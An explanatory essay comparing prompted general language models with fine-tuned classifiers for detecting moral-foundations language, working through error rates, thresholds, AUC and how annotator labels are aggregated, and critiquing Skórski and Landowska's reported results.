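# Can language models be relied on for ethically sensitive content analysis?

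## What is ethically sensitive content analysis, and what tools do it?

Ethically sensitive content analysis is the use of software to find moral appeals, abuse or signs of distress in text, in settings where a wrong answer can harm someone. Researchers, online platforms and public bodies use it because they have far more text than people could read. Their two main options are to write instructions for a general language model, such as Claude or GPT, which is trained for many tasks, or to train a specialised classifier, which learns one task from examples that people have labelled. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared the two on moral language and argued that the general models missed too much of it to replace trained classifiers.

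One use is measuring moral language in public debate. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) describes studies that related moral framing to charitable donations around Hurricane Sandy and predicted violence at the Baltimore protests from moral rhetoric online. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) measures the moral language in toxic political posts.

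Platforms also use such software to flag harmful posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) traces how moderation began with searches for slurs and insults, moved to classifiers trained on thousands of hand-labelled posts, and now also uses language models that can apply a written policy to a post. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to keep it for the sarcastic or ambiguous posts that smaller models get wrong.

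A helpline or a school might also use software to screen messages for writers who may be in danger, so that staff can step in.

These uses are ethically sensitive partly because errors can harm people. If the software misses a threat, the target stays exposed, and if it flags an innocent post, the writer may lose their account. In research the harm is less direct, but a tool that overlooks one group's moral vocabulary will misdescribe that group. People also disagree about the right answer. The coding guide for one collection of labelled posts gives the example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible", which could express a concern for women's equality or a religious concern for purity, depending on who wrote it. The reference label, which is the answer a tool is scored against, therefore records human judgements.

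### Moral foundations theory and its three corpora

Most research on detecting moral language relies on moral foundations theory, a psychological account that Jonathan Haidt and colleagues have developed since 2004. The theory holds that moral judgements grow out of a few intuitions that exist across cultures, though cultures and individuals weigh them differently. The original version has five intuitions. The examples below are Skórski and Landowska's.

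| Foundation | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from harm | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, not cheating | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and tradition | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
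| Sanctity | Keeping body and sacred things pure | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

Each foundation is a label, and a text can have several labels or none. A post that condemns cruelty and one that praises kindness are both labeled as care. The label doesn't indicate whether the writer is right. Some papers call sanctity "purity". A recent revision of the theory splits fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit).

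The examples in the table are easy because they contain words like "sacred" and "equal", which real posts often don't. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) told the annotators of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* to count a sports fan's "No matter what, it's [my team] forever!" as loyalty, although no word in it means loyalty.

Researchers train and test their tools mainly on three collections of labelled text, or corpora. Hoover and colleagues built the Twitter corpus from 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and the 2016 US presidential election. Thirteen trained students labelled the tweets, with at least three labelling each one. Trager and colleagues built the Reddit corpus in much the same way, from 16,123 comments in 12 forums covering US politics, French politics and everyday life. Later comparisons use the counts in the released files (34,987 distinct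 tweets and 17,886 comments) rather than those reported in the papers.

The news corpus has 1,010 articles, most of them about politics. Its 854 online annotators each looked for one foundation at a time and highlighted the passages that expressed it. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) split the articles into 34,262 sentences and combined them with the tweets and comments, for a total of 87,135 texts.

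Moral language is much more common in these corpora than in ordinary text. The Twitter and Reddit teams found too little of it in random samples, so they ranked posts by their similarity to a list of moral words and took a large share of their samples from the top. In the pooled set, at least one annotator saw care in 31.5% of the texts and sanctity in 18.8%. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) gives estimates that only 2% to 5% of everyday speech and donated social media posts have any moral content. This difference alone may make a tool that does well on the corpora do much worse on ordinary text, as the arithmetic further down shows.

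### Four families of tool

The oldest tools are word lists. The software splits a text into words, counts those on the list for each moral foundation, such as care, and divides each count by the length of the text. The first Moral Foundations Dictionary had nearly 600 words and its successor about 2,100. The extended version (eMFD) has about 3,270 and gives each word a weight for every foundation. "Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time they saw it. A text's score for a foundation is the average weight of its words that appear in the eMFD.

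Word lists are transparent and take very little computing power. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, ran the eMFD word list over more than 634 million articles in 65 languages, as it reported in *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile*. Researchers still use the list. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) applied it to TikTok and Instagram captions about the 2024 US election.

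A word list ignores context. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 140-word post about a sister's drug addiction that the second dictionary marked as concerning authority because it contained the word "refuses" once. The dictionary also links "father" with authority and "mother" with care, so a post gets a moral score just for mentioning a parent.

Fine-tuned encoders take context into account. An encoder, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, is a fairly small language model that turns a text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. Nguyen and colleagues built their tool, Mformer, from RoBERTa. It works as follows:

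1. The software breaks the text into pieces and puts a special marker at the start.
2. Twelve layers of the model process all the pieces together, so that the numbers for each piece come to depend on its neighbours.
3. A small final network takes the 768 numbers that now stand for the marker and converts them into a score between 0 and 1 for one foundation.
4. In training, the software compares this score with the reference label and adjusts the model to shrink the difference.

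Mformer consists of five such models, one for each foundation. MoralBERT, the tool used in the election toxicity study, returns ten scores because it scores the virtue and vice of each foundation separately.

The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of moral dilemmas on Reddit, replacing the second dictionary with Mformer. The earlier analysis had found every foundation except fairness to be prominent in posts about family and marriage, but the new one found only loyalty to be prominent.

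A prompted general model needs no training data from the user. In zero-shot prompting, the user writes an instruction that names the foundations, adds the text and asks for an answer in a fixed format. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the instruction. Prompting is appealing because someone with no machine-learning skills can have a working tool in an afternoon, and can change what it looks for by editing a sentence.

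Researchers have also fine-tuned large language models. In a later revision of their paper, Trager and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, using a method that adjusts only a small set of weights. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on between 50 and 30,000 labelled texts. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, built CHARM on a lightweight language model and combined it with signals from hate speech. A language model fine-tuned in this way is also a specialised classifier, so it is slightly misleading to present the choice as one between language models and classifiers. The options differ in whether the model has trained on labelled examples of the task.

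### From scores to error rates

To turn an encoder's score into a decision, someone must pick a threshold above which the tool flags a text. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In one analysis, Nguyen and colleagues marked only the highest-scoring 20% of posts for each foundation, because they preferred missing some cases to including wrong ones.

A prompted model usually answers just yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Chen and colleagues partly got around this by having their models answer 1 or 0, then rescaling the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers into a score. This requires the provider to expose those probabilities, and the official interface for DeepSeek-V3, one of their main models, did not fully do so.

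An invented example shows how the error measures work. Of 1,000 posts, 100 appeal to loyalty according to the reference labels, a share close to that in the Reddit corpus.

| | Tool flags the post | Tool does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to loyalty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the tool misses, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches, here 60%, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100% at any given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are true cases, here 60 out of 150, or 40%.

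Plain accuracy is not much help here. The tool gets 870 of the 1,000 posts right, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 900 right. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post or only the one it rates most likely to qualify.

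F1 depends on the threshold, though. Suppose the user lowers it, and the tool now catches 80 of the 100 true cases but wrongly flags 225 other posts. It misses half as many appeals to loyalty as before, but precision drops to 26% and F1 to about 0.40. Whether the tool is now better or worse depends on how serious a miss is.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence, the share of texts that are truly positive. If only 30 of the 1,000 posts appealed to loyalty, which is nearer to the estimates for everyday communication, the tool at its original threshold would correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 97 others. Precision would fall from 40% to 16% and F1 from 0.48 to 0.25, even though the tool's error rates had not changed.

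AUC (area under the curve) avoids both problems because it depends only on how a tool ranks texts. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, 100 positive and 900 negative posts make 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 means that the positive post scores higher in 76,500 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mformer's AUC on the pooled test texts was between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the foundation. On the news sentences alone it was 0.71 to 0.75, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect is related to the rough way highlighted passages were converted into sentence labels.

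A classifier with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. Skórski and Landowska's DeBERTa model had an AUC of 0.86 for sanctity on Reddit but a precision of only 0.36. They report no AUC for the prompted models, so comparisons between the two kinds of tool have to use mainly error rates, precision, recall and F1, which all depend on the classifier's threshold.

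## Do general language models miss more than specialised classifiers?

Skórski and Landowska do not number their premises, but their case against prompted models comes apart into four claims:

1. In uses such as content moderation, a tool that overlooks moral content can do serious harm.
2. General language models overlook more of it than specialised classifiers do.
3. Better prompts do not repair this.
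4. Specialised classifiers make fewer errors overall, so a better option exists.

The paper's introduction points out that researchers have no evidence to guide their choice of tool, and calls for systematic testing before anyone deploys one. The paper ends with a much stronger conclusion, that prompting "cannot reliably substitute for task-specific fine-tuning" and that the field "must prioritize specialized models for moral analysis", with mandatory human oversight wherever general models do such work.

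The call for testing is easy to accept, and would be even if the general models had done better. It is justified as long as errors matter and nobody could have predicted which kind of model would do better. The preference for specialised classifiers is harder to establish, because all four claims must be true and must remain true for whatever models, texts and labels the user has.

Skórski and Landowska discuss the claim about harm only briefly. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about their later work, argues it more fully: when a moderation system fails to detect threats or calls to violence, everyone bears the consequences, while a system that flags some borderline posts mostly causes frustration. The article, however, uses this argument to support general models. Skórski and Landowska's *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), posted a month after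 *The Moral Gap*, used a different method to determine the correct answers and found that general models missed 19.4% of moral content, while human annotators missed 52.7%. Whether a concern about missed cases favours general models or specialised classifiers therefore depends on their error rates.

### How the test worked

Skórski and Landowska used the Twitter and Reddit corpora and left out the news articles. They merged the Reddit labels for equality and proportionality back into fairness, and treated "thin morality", a moral judgement that fits no particular foundation, as no foundation. They counted a text as positive for a foundation such as loyalty if even one annotator had marked it so, which means that a tool can be scored as missing a case that only one annotator saw.

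Their specialised classifier was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small encoder from Microsoft, which they label "BERT" in their results. They trained it on four fifths of a corpus and tested it on the rest. For Reddit, the training set was about 14,300 labelled comments.

The general models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI. The companies released them between July 2024 and May 2025, and all five have since had successors. The test compared a classifier trained on thousands of these particular annotators' decisions with models given only a written instruction. This comparison fairly shows what a user would get from each option, but it is a less fair measure of how well the models understand moral language.

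Skórski and Landowska are inconsistent about which models they tested. One model appears as "GPT-o1-mini" in the list of contributions, "GPT-o4-mini" in the table of specifications and "o4-mini" in the results. It is almost certainly o4-mini, because they date it to April 2025, when OpenAI released that model. They also date "version 3.5" of Claude Sonnet to February 2025, when Anthropic released 3.7, and their results tables have rows for 3.7 but none for 3.5. In one sentence they report F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on Reddit 0.21 is the lowest score of Haiku 3.5 and 0.78 is the highest of Sonnet 4.

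The Reddit results for a longer prompt that Skórski and Landowska also tried contain a worse error. All six rows for o4-mini match those for Haiku 3.5 to the third decimal, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. They posted only one version of the preprint, in July 2025, so the errors remain. The results for the simple prompt show no such duplication.

### Results under the simple prompt

The table compares DeBERTa with Claude Sonnet 4, the newest general model in the test, on Reddit comments.

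| | Missed: DeBERTa | Missed: Sonnet 4 | False alarms: DeBERTa | False alarms: Sonnet 4 | F1: DeBERTa | F1: Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 15.6% | 31.6% | 21.7% | 19.2% | 0.706 | 0.613 |
| Fairness | 21.5% | 49.3% | 27.5% | 20.1% | 0.643 | 0.518 |
| Loyalty | 20.2% | 53.5% | 19.4% | 10.0% | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| Authority | 13.7% | 57.3% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 0.590 | 0.421 |
| Sanctity | 13.1% | 69.5% | 29.3% | 6.4% | 0.439 | 0.327 |
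| Any moral content | 22.1% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 36.9% | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the comments that appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity. The smaller general models did worse. GPT-4o-mini missed 89% of the loyalty comments and 90% of the sanctity comments, and o4-mini, which generates reasoning before it answers, missed 80% and 86%. Skórski and Landowska summarise the miss rates for loyalty and sanctity as 58% to 90%, but this range leaves out the lowest of those rates in their table, Sonnet 4's 53.5% on loyalty.

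In the bottom row, by contrast, where the question was only whether a comment had any moral content, Sonnet 4 missed slightly less than DeBERTa but raised many more false alarms. The same happened on Twitter, where Sonnet 4 missed 15.2% and DeBERTa 17.6%, with false alarm rates of 32.8% and 7.5%. So Sonnet 4 detects moral language but has trouble identifying which kind it is.

On Twitter, the classifier's lead on the five foundations was larger. DeBERTa's F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.79, and Sonnet 4's from 0.42 to 0.67. The Twitter results for fairness and care are the easiest to interpret because they don't require weighing misses against false alarms. On fairness, DeBERTa missed fewer cases (23.2% against 32.2%) and had a lower false alarm rate (11.1% against 19.7%). On care, both models missed about a quarter of the cases, but Sonnet 4 raised three times as many false alarms.

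### One classifier at two thresholds

The Reddit comparison is less clear. DeBERTa missed less on all five foundations, but it also raised more false alarms on all five. Any tool can miss less by flagging more, so the miss rates alone don't show that DeBERTa is better at the task.

DeBERTa's reported figures are also inconsistent. The false negative rate and recall should add up to 1, and they do for the prompted models, but in nine of DeBERTa's twelve rows they don't. On Reddit authority, for example, its false negative rate is 0.137, which should mean a recall of 0.863, but the recall in the same row is 0.638.

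The most likely explanation is that Skórski and Landowska applied two different thresholds to DeBERTa's scores. One would keep the balanced error rate low (the average of the two error rates, which they define among their measures), and it would have produced the error columns. The other would give a high F1. In the three rows where the figures are consistent, the two thresholds are presumably the same. They don't state any of this, so it is an inference, but it fits the numbers well.

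The prompted models had no threshold to adjust, so all their measures came from one set of answers. The table's DeBERTa figures combine the low miss rate of one threshold setting with the F1 of another, so nobody could deploy a tool that achieves both.

We can use the published figures to calculate the counts for loyalty on Reddit in the second setting. Of 1,000 comments, 111 appeal to loyalty according to the reference labels. With a recall of 0.639, DeBERTa catches 71 of them and misses 40. Its precision of 0.471 implies that it flagged about 151 comments in total, 80 of them false alarms.

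| Per 1,000 Reddit comments, 111 of which appeal to loyalty | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, at the threshold behind its error rates | 22 | 172 |
| DeBERTa, at the threshold behind its F1 | 40 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 89 |

At the threshold used to compute its F1 score, DeBERTa misses less than Sonnet 4 and also raises fewer false alarms. The published miss rates differ by 33 percentage points, but the difference is about half that, 17 points, when the two models raise roughly the same number of false alarms.

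The same calculation shows that Sonnet 4 did not outperform DeBERTa in the one case where it appeared to, detecting any moral content on Reddit. DeBERTa missed 13.8% of cases at the threshold used for its F1 score, with a false alarm rate of roughly 35%. Sonnet 4 was worse on both measures, missing 17.8% of cases with a false alarm rate of 36.9%.

Skórski and Landowska's graphs address the threshold problem better than their tables do. They plotted ROC curves for DeBERTa, which show the share of true cases it catches against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Each prompted model appears as a single dot. The dots fell below the DeBERTa curves, so for each dot there is a DeBERTa threshold that gives the same false alarm rate and fewer misses. Because the curves cover every threshold, a favourable choice of threshold cannot have produced this result.

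So the direction of the finding holds, but not its published size. The F1 scores also need some caution, because Skórski and Landowska don't describe how they picked the threshold. If they picked it by looking at the test posts, DeBERTa's F1 is a little higher than a user could expect on new posts of the same kind.

They give no margins of error either, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. If the prompted models labelled the same fifth of the Reddit corpus as DeBERTa, they labelled about 3,600 comments, including some 400 appeals to loyalty. The margin of error on Sonnet 4's miss rate would then be about five percentage points either way.

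### Do other comparisons agree?

Skórski and Landowska present their study as the first comprehensive comparison of its kind. Earlier evidence was limited, but Chen and colleagues cite two evaluations from 2024 in which prompted models performed worse than fine-tuned ones.

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) reported the more optimistic result in *Large Language Models meet moral values*. They prompted six general models to label Reddit comments, and GPT-4 did best. Skórski and Landowska object that this study used only one corpus, dropped the ambiguous comments and handled disagreement between annotators in an unusual way. The two results don't conflict in any case, because Bulla and colleagues compared the general models with a smaller model that also had no training on moral labels. All six general models beat it, but the study doesn't show how they would have fared against a classifier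 trained for the job.

For the 2026 version of their paper, Trager and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT with two general models, Llama 3 and Ministral, on their own Reddit corpus. They set the reference labels by majority vote, so a single annotator's mark was no longer enough. BERT reached an F1 of 0.45 on loyalty, while the general models, prompted without examples, reached between 0.14 and 0.21. On care, BERT scored 0.62 and the general models scored between 0.24 and 0.41. These results support the claim that general models do worse, but both of the general models tested have 8 billion parameters, which is small for a general model, so the results are weak evidence about the best ones.

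Chen and colleagues' method of turning GPT-4o-mini's answers into scores gives a prompted model an AUC, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on thresholds. Fu and Rizoiu (2026) reported those AUCs alongside the ones for Mformer, the fine-tuned encoders described earlier, and added F1 scores from their own runs.

| | AUC: Mformer | AUC: prompted GPT-4o-mini | F1: Mformer | F1: prompted GPT-4o-mini |
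|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Reddit | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Mformer beats the prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, in every comparison, as Skórski and Landowska would expect, though it has the advantage of having trained on all three corpora. On Reddit, GPT-4o-mini is far behind on F1 but close on AUC. It ranked the comments almost as well as Mformer did, but its threshold between yes and no was in a worse place. The two measures have different scales, so the gaps can't be directly subtracted. Still, a fair part of what looks like poor detection may be a badly placed threshold, which a user with some labelled posts and access to the model's probabilities could move. On Twitter, GPT-4o-mini is far behind on both measures, and a better threshold would not close the AUC gap.

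CHARM, Fu and Rizoiu's fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the best AUC on Reddit in their comparison, at 0.91. Trager and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when they fine-tuned Llama 3. Its F1 on loyalty rose from at most 0.17 to between 0.32 and 0.40, though BERT stayed ahead. Large language models can evidently do this task well, and the prompted ones fall short because they haven't been trained on the labels.

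All this gives a researcher with thousands of labelled posts good reason to use a specialised classifier to analyse more posts of the same kind. Someone without labelled posts can't train a classifier and has to borrow one trained on other people's texts. The Reddit and Twitter scores above don't show how well a borrowed classifier works.

### Do the scores show a limit in moral reasoning?

Besides reporting that general models score worse, Skórski and Landowska conclude that their findings "reveal fundamental limitations in LLMs' moral reasoning capabilities". They suggest that the models lack the nuanced understanding needed to recognise how moral foundations overlap in a text. Their evidence is that the models gave fewer labels per text than the annotators did, and caught fewer cases when the prompt no longer included an instruction to look hard.

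Their own error rates only partly support the first observation. On Reddit, Sonnet 4 caught 46.5% of the loyalty comments, and 35.4% of the comments it flagged for loyalty were correct. It therefore flagged about 31% more comments for loyalty than the reference labels contain, though often not the ones the annotators chose. Across all five foundations on Reddit, its error rates imply about 1.04 labels per comment, compared with 0.96 in the reference labels. On Twitter, however, it flagged only about half as many tweets for loyalty as the reference labels contain.

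"Under-detection" describes the Twitter results well but not the Reddit results, and the two problems need different remedies. A model that flags too little needs a lower threshold or an instruction to flag more readily. If a model labels the wrong comments as loyalty, it is applying a different concept of loyalty from the annotators', and telling it to flag more will mostly add false alarms.

The different idea of loyalty could be a failure of understanding, or it could arise because Sonnet 4 wasn't given the annotators' conventions. The Reddit annotators had two months of training and a manual with rules such as the one about sports fans. DeBERTa could learn these conventions from 14,300 examples. Sonnet 4 had only a short instruction, and a thoughtful person with the same instruction would probably also depart from the manual quite often.

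Treating these results as a measure of moral reasoning would also imply that DeBERTa is a better moral reasoner than Claude Sonnet 4, even though DeBERTa only produces scores and cannot give a reason for anything. DeBERTa is better at predicting which comments these annotators would label as loyalty, which is valuable for content analysis but is not moral reasoning.

The task is closer to reading comprehension than to moral reasoning, since the labels don't record whether the writer is right. A person could reason well about whether to report a colleague's misconduct without having heard of sanctity as a category.

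Philosophers who study how to test language models' moral abilities have mostly worried about the opposite mistake, reading too much into high scores. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations focus on whether a model can match human judgements. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares a model that predicts popular moral verdicts to a system that reproduces common human errors in arithmetic, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, without understanding any mathematics. It also describes experiments from 2022 in which models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but still made basic moral errors. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

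Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities make a similar argument in a *Nature* paper. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which employs one of them, they argue that a good test has to show how and why a model responds to a moral scenario as it does. Agreement with annotators shows neither. If a model can score well on such a test despite poor reasoning, it can also score badly despite decent reasoning, so the objection also applies to Skórski and Landowska's conclusion.

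Some evidence from inside the models also makes a fundamental limit less likely. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could detect moral foundations in a model's internal activity with a simple linear method, especially in the middle layers. If that holds for the models that Skórski and Landowska tested, the information was present internally, and the errors arose as the models produced their answers. The paper also lists findings that these internal representations can be brittle and biased, so their presence doesn't prove understanding.

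Skórski and Landowska extend their warning to chatbots and decision aids, but tested neither. A chatbot advising someone about a dying parent does not have to name a moral foundation, and its advice could be good or bad whatever its F1 score on loyalty.

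## Who decides what counts as a miss?

The miss rates in the last section depend on how Skórski and Landowska combined several annotators' judgements into one label. Annotators disagree more often than the usual agreement figures suggest. Going by the agreement scores in *Beyond Human Judgment*, two trained coders reading the same Reddit comment agreed on whether it involved loyalty roughly 91% of the time, but in most of those cases they agreed that it didn't.

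Under the inclusive rule, which needs only one coder's mark, about 11% of the Reddit comments count as appeals to loyalty. Trager and colleagues required at least half of a comment's coders to agree, and counted 598 out of 16,123, or under 4%. For sanctity, the share drops from about 10% under the inclusive rule to about 2% under theirs. So most coders had seen no appeal to loyalty in around two thirds of the loyalty comments that the tools had to find in *The Moral Gap*, and no appeal to sanctity in around four fifths of the sanctity comments.

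### Three ways to build a reference label

The inclusive rule has a decent rationale. Moral signals can be faint, and a busy annotator will miss some. A majority vote can also discard a minority's reading. The Reddit coders were undergraduates at one private university. They leaned liberal and came from richer families than the average American, so a religious reading of a comment might easily have lost the vote.

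The drawback of the inclusive rule is that every annotator's mistaken marks enter the ground truth, so adding annotators makes a corpus appear to contain more moral appeals. Suppose each annotator wrongly marks 2% of the texts that have no appeal to loyalty. If they work independently, three annotators will wrongly mark about 6% of those texts between them, and five will wrongly mark about 10%.

A majority rule filters out most isolated slips but also discards readings that only one person had. Suppose three annotators read 100 texts. Two of the three mark 20 texts as appeals to loyalty, only one marks another 30, and nobody marks the other 50. Tool A flags all 20 texts with two marks and 5 of the 30 with one. Tool B flags 15 of the 20 and 25 of the 30. Under a majority rule, Tool A misses no texts and Tool B misses 5. If one annotator's mark is enough, Tool A misses 25 and Tool B misses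 10.

| | Missed, inclusive rule | False alarms, inclusive rule | Missed, majority rule | False alarms, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Tool B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 50 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |

Tool A misses half of the cases under the inclusive rule and none under the majority rule. Tool B looks much better under the inclusive rule and much worse under the majority rule, although neither tool's answers have changed.

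The annotators don't do well under the inclusive rule either. They would each have had to mark all 50 positive texts, which makes 150 marks, and they made 70. The average annotator therefore "missed" 53%, slightly more than Tool A. The same arithmetic on the Reddit corpus, using the loyalty shares above and three or four coders per comment, gives an average coder who missed about half of the loyalty comments or a little more. Sonnet 4's 53.5% is in the same range. *The Moral Gap* has no human figure to compare it with, and without one a reader will naturally take 53.5% as a sign that the model is far worse than a person. (It was still somewhat worse. A coder cannot raise a false alarm under this rule, because the coder's own mark makes the text positive, whereas Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 10% of the other comments.)

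The third method, the Dawid-Skene model, tries to work out whom to trust. It assumes that each text has a true label nobody can see, and that each annotator has their own error rates. For a text with votes y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last annotator, J:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × … × θ_J(y_J | k)

Here π(k) is the share of all texts whose true label is k, and θ₁(y₁ | k) is the chance that the first annotator votes y₁ when the true label is k. A label is more probable if it is common and if these annotators would often vote this way when it is true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for "loyalty" and for "not loyalty", then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.

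Suppose 10% of texts appeal to loyalty, and each of three annotators misses half of those appeals and wrongly marks 5% of the other texts. If one of them marks a text and two don't, the odds that it is a true case are

(0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.50 ÷ 0.05) × (0.50 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.31

which is a probability of about 24%. The inclusive rule would have called this text positive and the majority rule would have called it negative. But if the annotator who marked it is a careful one, who wrongly marks only 1% of texts, the probability rises to 61%, and one vote outweighs two.

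Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method has to estimate them from the same votes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps:

1. Take the current estimates of the error rates and compute how probable each label is for every text.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the truth, and re-estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator errs.

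The estimates stabilise after enough rounds. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a different optimiser on the same kind of model and added a weak starting assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

The method recovers the right answer fairly well when there is one. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose errors were known. With three annotators per item, none of them systematically wrong, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When the simulated annotators erred more on one class than on the other, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. Moral annotation looks like the second case, since people overlook moral content far more often than they invent it.

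A tin of tomatoes belongs to one price category whatever the annotators think. It is less clear that moral language has a right answer of this kind. The coding guide's ambiguous remark about abortion may have had a definite meaning for its writer, but the annotators can't tell what it was, and more votes won't reveal it. The right label for the sports fan's "my team forever" depends on a convention in the manual. Dawid-Skene counts both a different reading of the text and a lapse of attention as annotator error.

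Dawid-Skene also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models as annotators. Two of them share training data and prompts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Dawid-Skene treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when given each model's true error rates. The example concerns models, but five students who trained together for two months are also unlikely to err independently.

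### The study that reversed the result

*Beyond Human Judgment*, which Skórski and Landowska posted in August 2025, applied a version of Dawid-Skene to all three moral foundations corpora, which contain more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people on over 100,000 texts. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The miss rates mentioned earlier, 19.4% for the models and 52.7% for the human annotators, are averages across foundations and corpora. The models had a higher false positive rate, 16.1% against the annotators' 10.1%. For 1,000 texts of which 100 are truly positive, these rates would give the models 19 misses and 145 false alarms, compared with 53 misses and 91 false alarms for the annotators.

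Sonnet 4 was in both studies, and both used the Reddit corpus, so its results can be set side by side.

| Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit | Missed: *The Moral Gap* | Missed: *Beyond Human Judgment* | False alarms: *The Moral Gap* | False alarms: *Beyond Human Judgment* | Missed by the average coder (*Beyond Human Judgment*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 42.4% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% | 40.9% |
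| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 52.4% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% | 56.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 55.4% |

A model that had missed seven in ten sanctity comments in July missed one in thirteen in August.

Part of the change could come from the prompt. *Beyond Human Judgment* prints its prompt, a few lines that tell the model to mark a foundation as true if the text expresses moral values from it. *The Moral Gap* does not print its prompt. Sonnet 4 did behave differently in the two studies, since the error rates imply that it flagged about 14% of the comments for loyalty in the first and at least 19.5%, probably a few points more, in the second.

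But more frequent flagging can't account for most of the fall in the miss rate. *The Moral Gap* also tested a longer prompt, under which Sonnet 4 flagged a little over a fifth of the comments for loyalty, not far from its share in the later study. It still missed around 45% of the loyalty comments under the inclusive rule, compared with under 9% in the later study. Since the amount of flagging was broadly similar, most of the difference must come from the labels.

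### The models helped to define the labels

To score a model, *Beyond Human Judgment* added it to the pool of annotators and estimated the new labels again. This creates another problem, because the model's answers influenced which texts counted as truly positive, and the study then scored the model on those texts.

The published error rates show roughly how much the model's vote counted. For loyalty on Reddit, a "no" from Sonnet 4 divides the odds that a comment is a true case by about 9. A "no" from the average coder divides them by less than 2, because coders miss so many true cases. The three annotators in the worked example have error rates close to those of the average Reddit coder. When only one of the three marked the text, there was a 24% chance that it was a true case. A "yes" from Sonnet 4 raises that chance to 59%, and a "no" lowers it to 3%.

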